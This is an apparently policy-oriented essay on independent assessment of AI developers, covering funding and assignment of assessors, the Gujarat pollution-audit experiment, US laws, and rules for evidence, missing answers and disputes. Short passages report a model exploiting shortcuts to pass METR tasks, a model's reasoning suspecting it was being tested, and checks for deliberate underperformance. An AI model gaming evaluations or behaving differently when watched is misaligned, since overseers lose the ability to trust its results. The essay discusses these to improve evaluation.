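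The comparison with credit rating agencies works badly for FLI, the Transparency Index and SaferAI because their ratings are unsolicited. A developer can refuse to help them but can't hire a more lenient reviewer. These raters can work fairly cheaply from public documents, unlike agencies analysing complex securities, but they see much less than an embedded assessor. Readers therefore have to choose between raters that developers can't easily influence and assessors that know more.

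AI ratings also have almost no legal force. A C+ brings an AI developer no benefit comparable to the lower capital requirements that came with a AAA rating, so developers have less incentive to buy a good result for now. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which will give them a stronger reason to care who audits them.

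## Who should pay and choose the assessor?

The best evidence favours taking both decisions away from the company under assessment. In an Indian experiment with pollution audits, auditors reported far more honestly when factories could neither choose nor pay them, although the experiment also introduced spot checks and raised auditors' pay. Researchers have proposed a similar system for AI, funded by compulsory fees from developers. Some American states have passed laws on independent AI assessment, but these focus more on who qualifies as an assessor than on who chooses one.

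### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, many of the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the environmental regulator an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure pollution in its air and wastewater.

This system had safeguards on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

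Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. They left 240 under the old rules and randomly chose the other 233 for new ones:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
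- Auditors got a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

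Near the end, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old rules. The table shows how many readings for particles in boiler smoke were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance for about 29% of readings. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations at the plants under the new ones, so better auditors don't explain the change.

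Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator issued a closure notice or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where penalties were likely. Governments took binding action on only one of the 211 adverse findings about AI models that the Belfer Center studied, so better assessors alone may not achieve much.

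### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment can't show which of the new rules mattered, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on one another. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can take higher pay and still file a false report. If plants can choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in clients even when there are spot checks. And an auditor whom the plant can't dismiss may still do a careless audit if the fee doesn't cover the cost of a proper one.

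The evidence that paying for accuracy helped is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But the researchers didn't randomise the bonus separately, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the rise.

The experiment also didn't test compulsory fees, because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves. Fees from the plants would probably have worked much the same if no plant could withhold its payment after a bad report.

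AI assessment differs from pollution auditing in more important ways. Two laboratories measuring the same chimney can expect similar numbers. Assessors have no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to deceive its users, so an accuracy bonus would be hard to calculate. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the study, so replacing one was easy.

Spot checks work best on people who file many reports. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of being repeated by a checker, the chance that at least one is repeated is about 89% (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>). At the same rate, an AI assessor that completes only two assessments a year would have a 36% chance of having at least one checked. Whoever checks AI assessors should therefore repeat a few tests from every assessment instead of repeating a few whole assessments.

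The study lasted only two years, and its authors warn that auditors and the colleges checking them might collude in the long run. Even so, the regulator was changing its rules to make audits independent, according to 3ie, a research organisation that helped fund the study.

### A compulsory fund for AI assessment

Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund for independent verification organisations (IVOs), assessors that a public authority licenses or designates to check AI systems against stated criteria. Developers would have to pay into it in advance, with fees based on how much work their models require. Companies that use AI built by others would contribute later, as the system grew to cover them.

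A fund administrator would collect the money and assign the work, and neither developers nor assessors would have a say in running the fund. Qualified assessors would bid by submitting plans that set out the question, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee would judge each plan's technical quality, security and staffing before comparing prices. The developer could object that an assessor had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't choose a replacement.

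The administrator would pay the assessor for completed stages of work, such as assembling a package of evidence that others can inspect. The assessor would earn nothing extra for a favourable conclusion or for finding more failures. It also couldn't sell the developer advice on fixing the problems it found.

Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating tests, investigating incidents and checking that fixes work. Neither the companies that pay into the fund nor the original assessor could veto its use. These checks would resemble Gujarat's spot checks, but the administrator would fund them in response to documented risks or gaps in the evidence. A separate body would review a random sample of assessments.

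The proposal's biggest departure from the Gujarat experiment is replacing the lottery with a committee. This makes sense because AI assessors have different skills, and an expert on cyberattacks may know little about biology. But companies can lobby a committee, unlike a lottery. As a compromise, the committee could decide who is qualified and then draw lots. The proposal already allows rotation when several assessors qualify.

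In a related proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy nonprofit, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh called in September 2026 for an independent clearinghouse to both accredit and fund AI evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues quote them as saying that assessors who want repeat business have a reason to present results in a "favorable light rather than the most accurate" one. Kalkar and colleagues would house the fund within the body that designates assessors but govern it separately. This arrangement adds bureaucracy but makes it harder for one hostile official to take away both an assessor's status and its income.

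Developers could also set up a fund voluntarily. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* cites the German inspection bodies known as TÜV, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The precedent is encouraging, but boiler owners wanted honest inspections because an explosion would destroy their own factories, while many of the harms from an AI model would fall on people other than its developer.

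Anthropic supports pooled funding, licensing and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom campaigns for independent verification organisations (IVOs), so it has a reason to publicise such support. For now, Anthropic pays Accenture directly.

A company can voluntarily give up some control over a body that reviews it, as Meta did with its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on the company's platforms. Meta put $130 million for the board's first six years into an irrevocable trust, which also holds the members' contracts. Meta can't take that money back if it dislikes a decision, but the board still depends on Meta for later contributions.

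Other assessors refuse developers' money. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, took no payment for an audit of Google DeepMind and has a policy of refusing money from leading AI companies and their executives. But like METR, AVERI still needs a developer's permission for inside access.

### Older systems that charge companies

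Kalkar and colleagues borrow from several existing systems, each of which solves only part of the problem.

| System | What companies pay for | Who chooses the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| US audit oversight board | Supervision of auditors | The company chooses its own auditor |
| US drug user fees | The regulator's review of drug trials | The regulator does the review itself |
| UK "skilled person" reviews | An expert's review of the company | The regulator or the company |
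| Proposed AI fund | Assessments, repeat tests and administration | The fund administrator |

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, is funded by compulsory fees, but those companies still hire their own auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could revoke accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. This would be easier to introduce than a fund because it wouldn't interfere with developers' contracts. But developers would still have a reason to hire a lenient auditor, and the supervisor would have to catch bad audits afterwards. Gujarat's auditors also risked losing their certification under the old rules, and many still filed false reports. The regulator there barely reviewed the audits, though, so a more active supervisor might do better.

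Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees toward the Food and Drug Administration's review of their trials. They can't choose another reviewer, because only the agency can approve a drug. A similar system for AI would need a government agency with enough experts to judge the evidence itself.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to pay for a review by an outside expert, or "skilled person". This works better for investigating a specific concern than for routine assessment. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a version for AI that would send disputed findings to a panel of other assessors, paid from the reserve.

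None of these systems combines compulsory fees with an independent body that assigns private assessors. Congress considered a similar system for credit ratings after 2008, but the board that would have assigned the agencies never started work.

### What the law requires so far

The table summarises the main American measures, drawn from a survey of the legislation by Kalkar and colleagues as of October 2026.

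| Measure | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | From 2028, large developers of advanced models need an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Assessors can seek official designation as IVOs, but no developer has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
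| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | In a voluntary pilot, the state can approve up to five IVOs |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Very large developers would need an assessment every six months by a federally licensed IVO |

Illinois has the strongest requirement of the four state laws because developers can't opt out. Auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of the companies, but the survey lists no public body that would approve or assign them. Much will depend on how the state interprets independence, since an auditor could hold no shares in any developer and still get most of its income from two of them.

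California's SB 813 deals with the quality of assessors instead. To earn designation, an organisation must show a state agency its expertise, independence and documented methods. Designation could help a hospital or insurer decide whose report to trust, but a developer that expects a bad report can avoid being assessed.

Connecticut gives companies a reason to volunteer for assessment. A company that passes can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases, so it could presumably use the result to help defend itself in court. This makes a favourable result more valuable, much as capital rules did for a AAA rating, and could encourage companies to shop for a lenient IVO.

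Under the FRONTIER AI Act, the Department of Commerce would handle licensing, and CAISI, the government's AI testing institute, would develop evaluation standards. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that the bill would create a market for independent verification and attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. This is plausible, since compulsory assessments would guarantee demand. But assessments every six months may be too infrequent, because leading developers release a new model about every two months and could release three between assessments.

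Another federal proposal, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect IVOs from lawsuits, except those over wilful misconduct. This immunity could attract small assessors that can't afford to be sued, but it would remove a penalty for careless work.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means in practice. A developer and an evaluator could therefore disagree about whether the developer had met its obligation.

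### Too few assessors, with too much in common

Assigning assessors works badly if few are qualified. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a fund that barred it from either could lose some of the most experienced assessors. Annual audits in Illinois and federal assessments every six months would make the shortage worse.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an accreditation programme with several levels and specialities, so that a new firm could start with a narrow subject, such as cybersecurity, before assessing a whole company. Kalkar and colleagues would also let small assessors work together, with one responsible for the result, and would spend part of the fund on training and new entrants. These measures will take years to produce experienced assessors, so a law that requires frequent assessments too soon could encourage superficial ones.

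Duflo and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assign an auditor for several years when the auditor needs time to learn a client's business. An AI assessor assigned this way could learn how a company's systems work without relying on that company for its next job.

Independent funding won't help much if assessors and developers think alike. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology who warn of an ideological "monoculture", in which many assessors share social circles and ideas about AI risk with company staff. An assessor from this background might test carefully whether a chatbot helps with bioweapons but never check whether it gives disabled users worse answers.

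Public assessors can miss problems too. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe how the American government's regular tests of facial recognition failed for years to measure differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people. The government began measuring these differences only after outside researchers drew attention to them.

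Kalkar and colleagues would therefore include people who know the setting where customers use an AI system, such as teachers for a tutoring product. They also want IVOs to cover everyday harms as well as catastrophes. All four authors are affiliated with AI evaluation organisations, which could gain from a larger market. Still, a school does need different evidence from a national security agency. However, a broader remit would spread a small pool of assessors even more thinly.

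Another of their suggestions comes from forensic science, where laboratories can mix test cases with known answers into an examiner's routine work. Someone could give an AI assessor a model with planted flaws. Suppose the assessor finds seven of ten planted flaws, along with 14 real ones. If the two kinds are equally hard to find, the model probably has about 20 real flaws (14 ÷ 0.7). This would partly replace the repeat measurements in Gujarat, though it works only for the kinds of flaws that someone has thought to plant.

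### Pressure from companies and governments

A fund administrator could end up serving the companies that pay it. If the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index paid equal shares, each would provide about 11% of the money, which is above the SEC's 10% limit for credit rating agencies.

But a developer couldn't take its business elsewhere or legally stop paying. Companies would be more likely to lobby for a smaller budget or friendlier administrators. Kalkar and colleagues suggest fixed terms for committee members, rules on conflicts of interest, a yearly audit, and a public body to approve the fund's budget and fees. These safeguards reduce the risk, but someone still has to appoint the administrators, and companies could lobby that person too.

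Governments could put pressure on assessors as well, for instance by licensing only those who go easy on a favoured company. Secrecy makes this hard to detect. A commentary from the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticises the American government's own testing framework for keeping secret its criteria, the companies it covers and the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials treat companies equally.

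A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) raises the related objection that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both helps set the classified benchmarks and decides which models meet them. The memo proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the testing and leave the final decision to the NSA. It estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that.

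These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff. Their money comes from the government rather than from AI developers, so companies have less power to pressure them. But they depend on the agencies that sponsor them and may be reluctant to contradict them.

An independent nonprofit might be better protected. Kalkar and colleagues point to ABET, which accredits American engineering degrees using published criteria, expert reviewers and an appeals process. A government could still require developers to use assessors approved by such a nonprofit, without itself deciding which ones qualified.

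### False comfort from an official stamp

Even an honest assessment can do harm if people read too much into it. In a July 2026 article in *Transformer*, a publication about AI, Keller Scholl warned that independent audits could give "a false sense of safety". Kalkar and colleagues cite the article as a source on the failure of credit ratings before 2008.

Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, and that an assessment passes every safe model but catches only half of the dangerous ones. About 5.3% of the models that pass are dangerous (0.05 ÷ 0.95), roughly half the original rate. But if customers treat a pass as proof of safety and use those models three times as much, their total exposure to dangerous models rises by more than half. The assessment reduces exposure only if use increases by a factor of less than about 1.9.

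Companies can also overstate what a narrow result shows. According to Raji and colleagues, the facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy under a civil liberties group's test method, but this did not address the legal and ethical objections to how it had collected people's photographs. Apollo Research, itself an assessor, acknowledges false confidence and "safety washing" among the risks of audits in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*.

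The objection is strongest against voluntary schemes in which developers choose their assessors, because companies that expect to fail will stay out and the rest can look for a lenient assessor. It is weaker against compulsory assessment, though a law that requires only a superficial check could still give companies approval they haven't earned.

One remedy is to tell readers how thorough an assessment was. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides at the lowest level and can rule out serious deception by the company at the highest. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so auditors today can honestly claim only the lower two.

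An assessment should also expire when the system changes enough to undermine its findings. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a particular version and use, so a model that passed for drafting emails would need a separate assessment before an employer used it to screen job applicants.

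## How should a rater handle evidence, silence and disputes?

Whoever pays for a rating, the rater can adopt rules that make the rating harder to manipulate. It can prefer evidence that others can check, test the product that customers use and keep its test questions secret. It can also decide in advance how a missing answer affects the grade and how a company can challenge a result. All of these rules have drawbacks, and some that prevent manipulation also make a grade harder to defend.

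### Evidence that others can check

A survey answer is weak evidence because the company writes it and the rater usually can't verify it. Legally required documents are better because a false statement can bring a penalty, and audited figures are better still. Using these sources also lets a rater keep rating a company that stops cooperating, as US News did when it used accreditation figures to rank law schools that had stopped cooperating.

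Public documents cover little of what happens inside an AI developer, and auditors have checked hardly any of those documents. A rater that ignored self-reports would know almost nothing about how a company supervises its own AI agents. A rater could instead accept self-reports, label them as such and check some at random.

Suppose a rater has 40 criteria, each covering one policy that a company describes, and the company doesn't follow four of those policies. If the rater picks ten criteria at random to investigate, it has about a 70% chance of picking at least one of those four (1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.70). Because the company can't predict the ten, it has a reason to follow all 40 policies. The rater still needs some evidence of what the company did, such as a release date or a former employee's account. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that assessors with inside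 access take random samples of a company's logs and compare its private documents with its public ones.

Testing through an ordinary customer account stops a developer from submitting a specially cautious version of its model. But the results arrive after release, when people may already have been harmed. A rater with early access could run the full test before release and then repeat a random part of it as a customer.

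Customer accounts also hide the model's raw reasoning. In its May 2026 guidance for evaluators, OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 evidence that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected it was being tested. A rater who saw only the answers would have missed those signs.

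Automatic scoring can mislead too. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, counting length as the time a person would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. METR lowered this to about six after human reviewers found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts. A rater should therefore read a sample of the model's work, even though this is slow.

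### Secret test questions

A developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen. OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks. But to test a closed model, a rater has to send its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer can record them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that companies promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent, and that auditors add a "canary", such as a unique string of characters, to their test files. If a later model can reproduce the string, the developer probably trained on the files. But a developer could remove the string and keep the questions, so a model's failure to reproduce it proves little. A stronger protection is to run the test inside a secure computing environment where neither side can see the other's material. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this,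 but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

A rater can also detect training on a test by comparing how a model handles public and secret requests. Suppose the rater writes 200 harmful requests of similar difficulty, publishes a random 100 and keeps the rest secret. A model then refuses 98% of the published requests but only 80% of the secret ones. Chance would usually produce a gap of less than about eight percentage points, so a gap of 18 means the model has probably learned the published requests rather than a general habit of refusing. The rater should use the score from the secret requests in its rating.

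Updating the questions makes scores harder to compare from year to year. When METR expanded its set of tasks and changed its testing software, it announced the change and retested models under the new setup. Retesting is the best solution, but it costs money, and developers may have withdrawn the older models.

### Should the rater publish its rubric?

A company that loses points under a published rubric can see why, and outsiders can check whether the rater treated its rivals the same way. SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks can be checked this way. Stelling and colleagues gave one framework 25% on whether other organisations would repeat the company's evaluations, because the company had promised to work with outside testers only if it judged that a release warranted it.

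A company's lawyers can use the same detail to work out what to write. Keeping the weights secret makes this harder, but it also prevents the company and readers from telling a harsh judgement from a biased one.

For documents, fairness matters more, so raters should publish the criteria, the weights and the reasons for each score. They can limit gaming by checking developers' practices at random. For tests, they can publish the method but keep the questions secret. This is compatible with ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department that asks evaluators to explain what they are measuring, how they measured it and why the method suits the purpose. Raters should also write down their criteria before they see any results, so that nobody can accuse them of changing the rules to reach a preferred ranking.

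### What should a missing answer cost?

Suppose a rater scores an invented company, Larch, on ten indicators worth up to ten points each. Public evidence earns Larch an average of seven points on six of them, for a total of 42. Larch gives no information on the other four, which concern security and its own use of its models. Companies that answer average five points on each of these.

The rater could give Larch zero for the missing indicators, give it the peer average or publish the range of possible totals. The table compares these three options in two cases, one where Larch is hiding weak practices that would earn two points each, and one where its practices are good but confidential and would earn eight points each.

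| Rule | Published total | If Larch deserves 50 | If Larch deserves 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 42 | 8 points too low | 32 points too low |
| Peer average | 62 | 12 points too high | 12 points too low |
| Range | 42–82 | The range includes 50 | The range includes 74 |

If a rater gives silent companies the average score of those that answer, any company that expects to score below its peers gains by staying silent, and each company that does so raises the average. Suppose five companies would score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 on an indicator. If the lowest two don't answer, they receive the average of the other three, which is 70. The company with 50 would then get 80 by not answering, and after that the company with 70 would get 90. Only the best company would still answer, and all five would score 90.

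Under the zero rule, a company never gains by staying silent. But the rule wrongly penalizes companies with good practices more than those with weak ones. If Larch stays silent, it loses 32 points if its practices are good and only eight if they are weak. Zero is still the right score when an indicator measures disclosure itself, as in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but for a safety indicator it treats a lack of evidence as proof of bad practice.

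A range is the most accurate of the three, but it is hard to use because Larch would advertise the 82 and its critics would quote the 42. Ranking companies by the bottom of their ranges would bring back the zero rule. When a range is very wide, the rater can publish "insufficient evidence" instead of a grade. Kalkar and colleagues argue that this should be a valid result of an assessment, so that a company can't pass by withholding information.

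Giving no grade can also reward a company for withdrawing, because a company heading for an F would rather not be graded. The rater should therefore list the company beside its rivals, name the missing items and state that the company has not passed.

*Frontier AI Auditing* is stricter with companies that refuse access without an adequate reason, and recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference. It cites rules from financial auditing, but under those rules an auditor who can't get enough evidence usually qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. That is closer to a rating of "insufficient evidence" than to a score of zero.

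A rater could combine these approaches by giving zero to companies that refuse without explanation and letting those that give a specific reason, such as a security risk, show the evidence to an outside assessor in confidence. If an assessor confirmed that two of Larch's four missing practices deserved eight points each, its range would narrow to 58–78. Someone would still have to judge whether each reason is good enough, and companies could dispute that judgment.

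A company may also be silent because it doesn't have the information. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside developer for data about its automated system and failed to give the state auditor complete data on time. A school that buys a chatbot could be in the same position. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore require developers to share information with assessors who evaluate their customers' products.

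### A procedure for disputes

A rater needs to correct mistakes quickly without letting companies bargain over grades. It could work in four steps:

1. It sends each company the evidence it has collected, without any grades, and allows two weeks for factual corrections. The company has to supply something that an outsider can check.
2. It publishes the grades on a fixed date, with an unedited reply of limited length from any company that wants one.
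3. If a company still disputes a judgement that could change its grade, a panel of outside experts reviews the question and publishes its answer.
4. It records every request, decision and change in a public log and leaves the old score visible.

Leaving out the grades in the first step keeps companies from learning how many points they need. The deadline stops a company from delaying bad news with new objections. OpenAI's complaint about the test of its parental alerts would belong in the first step, and its disagreement about Study Mode would go to the panel.

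The panel resembles the one Kalkar and colleagues propose. Under their plan, unresolved disputes would stay visible in the record. If a company fixed a problem, the assessor would test again and check that the fix hadn't broken something else.

Panels are expensive for a small rater. The Future of Life Institute's latest index covers nine companies on 37 indicators, which gives 333 results. If companies disputed only 5% of them, the panel would have about 17 cases. The third step therefore covers only disputes that could change a grade.

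Disputes over access need a different procedure, because the assessor can't finish without the information. Kalkar and colleagues propose that before testing begins, the assessor should list the evidence it needs. A company that objected would have to suggest an alternative, and if the two couldn't agree, an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. The European Union's Digital Services Act already lets large online platforms propose other ways to meet researchers' requests for data. No arbitration authority exists for AI assessments, so for now an assessor can only report that the company refused.

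Kalkar and colleagues would also give each audience a different amount of detail. The company and the body that approves assessors would receive the full report. A regulator or court would also receive it where the company had to fix something. People settling a dispute would see the parts relevant to it. A business using the model would learn how the model performs in that business's setting, but not the developer's trade secrets. Standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymous findings combined from many assessments. The public would get a statement of what the assessor examined, the overall result and its limits.

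This would remove one reason for refusing access, since a company could show an assessor a secret without making it public. But the public, which has the most reason to doubt a favourable result, would get the least evidence. Anonymous findings may also be easy to trace to a company because there are so few leading developers. Besides the short statement, a public rating would need at least the reasons for each grade and a list of what the company withheld.

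None of this would stop a company from suing. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer promise in its contract not to sue assessors over good-faith work within the agreed limits. This would protect an embedded assessor but not a nonprofit that rates the company without a contract.

### AEF-1 and its gaps

Assessors have started writing common rules for their own independence. In December 2025, Conrad Stosz and colleagues published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, through the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce's *Governance* page calls it a standard and checklist. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, and METR staff contributed to the standard, so the organisations that wrote the rules also have to follow them.

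*Frontier AI Auditing* and Kalkar and colleagues describe its main provisions:

- **Access.** The assessor and the company agree on what the assessor may examine and how it may use the information. The assessor chooses its own methods, including what counts as a failure.
- **Conflicts of interest.** Payment can't depend on the result. Assessors disclose possible conflicts, including financial dependence, and anyone who owns shares in the company directly, or whose immediate family does, can't take part in evaluating it.
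- **Publication.** The report identifies the assessor and the scope of the work, along with any limits on access or publication.

These rules make pressure from a developer more visible. The developer can still restrict an assessor, but not secretly if the assessor follows the standard. The ban on shareholders also rules out some of the few qualified experts.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the standard is far too weak. He says the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his invented example, a company offers an assessor four times their current salary during an evaluation. He also objects that the standard doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an assessor, and that an assessor's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

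Some of these gaps would be easy to close. An assessor could disclose job offers and its main donors' holdings, though some donors might leave as a result. Recent employment is harder to address because there are so few experts. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that if a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, recent employees could do narrow technical work but not lead the audit.

Bak-Coleman's hardest objection is that an assessor may soften its findings to get access next time. Disclosure doesn't remove that incentive. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recommends written terms that last several years and cover renewal. It found no public record of how long Kenya's access in a joint test of AI agents would last or whether it could be renewed. Under a long agreement, a developer couldn't punish one bad report by refusing the next test, but that risk would return as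 the agreement neared its end.

The AI Evaluator Forum has since gone further on commercial ties. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, it asks that embedded assessors have no other significant business with AI developers. Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture the same day, but the companies' other business together seems to fail this condition.

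### What developers and outsiders worry about

OpenAI's guidance on trustworthy evaluations is mainly technical. Under the guidance, evaluators should state whether they are measuring a model's full abilities, testing its safeguards or comparing it with other models. They should also describe the tools and budget the model had, and explain how they checked for problems such as shortcuts, refusals and deliberately poor performance. The guidance doesn't discuss who pays the evaluator, conflicts of interest or the right to publish.

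The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry group, also sees outside assessment as a supplement to a company's own work. It describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and add expertise "where appropriate", which in practice leaves much of the decision about when to use them to the developer.

Outsiders worry more about who evaluates. In September 2026, Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, published *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, which warns that close ties between assessors and company staff could create a "monoculture". OpenAI's technical advice can't prevent this, because an assessor could follow it perfectly and still share the developer's blind spots.

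*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives examples of these ties. A METR board member used to advise Transluce, and the head of another organisation, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman also dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", so he objects to the assessors' priorities as well as their connections. The ties he documents aren't evidence that anyone softened a finding, and a former employee can be a company's harshest critic.

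The two approaches mostly address different failures. Independent funding wouldn't have helped METR notice that GPT-5.4 was taking shortcuts, and better technique won't help readers if a developer can suppress the result. A rater should ask its assessors for both the technical details in OpenAI's guidance and the disclosures in AEF-1.

### Comparing the designs

The table compares how well each design works against gaming, contesting, exit and pressure through payment or access. A dash means little or no effect.

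| Design | Gaming | Contesting | Exit | Payment or access pressure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public or audited evidence | Makes false reports harder | Makes facts easier to settle | Lets the rating continue | – | Misses most internal practices |
| Tests of the released product | Prevent specially tuned entries | Outsiders can repeat them | Work without the company's help | Reduce dependence on early access | Results come after release |
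| Secret, renewed questions | Make training on the test harder | Make scores harder to defend | – | – | New questions and repeat tests |
| Published rubric with random checks | Catches some empty policies | Makes scores easier to defend | – | – | Evidence of practice is scarce |
| Zero for unexplained refusals | Discourages selective answers | Invites complaints | Makes silence costly | – | Someone must judge each reason |
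| "Insufficient evidence" for explained gaps | – | Gives companies less to dispute | Can help companies that would fail | – | Companies are harder to compare |
| Deadline, reply, panel and log | – | Separates errors from pressure | Gives companies a reason to engage | Exposes private requests | Staff time and panel fees |
| AEF-1 disclosure and share rules | – | Help answer claims of bias | – | Expose many conflicts | Fewer eligible assessors |
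| Access terms lasting several years | – | – | Make it harder to withdraw access | Weaken the threat of losing access | Developers may refuse them |
| Pooled fund that assigns assessors | Prevents shopping for a lenient assessor | – | Works only if payment is compulsory | Gives the strongest protection | Needs a law and an administrator |
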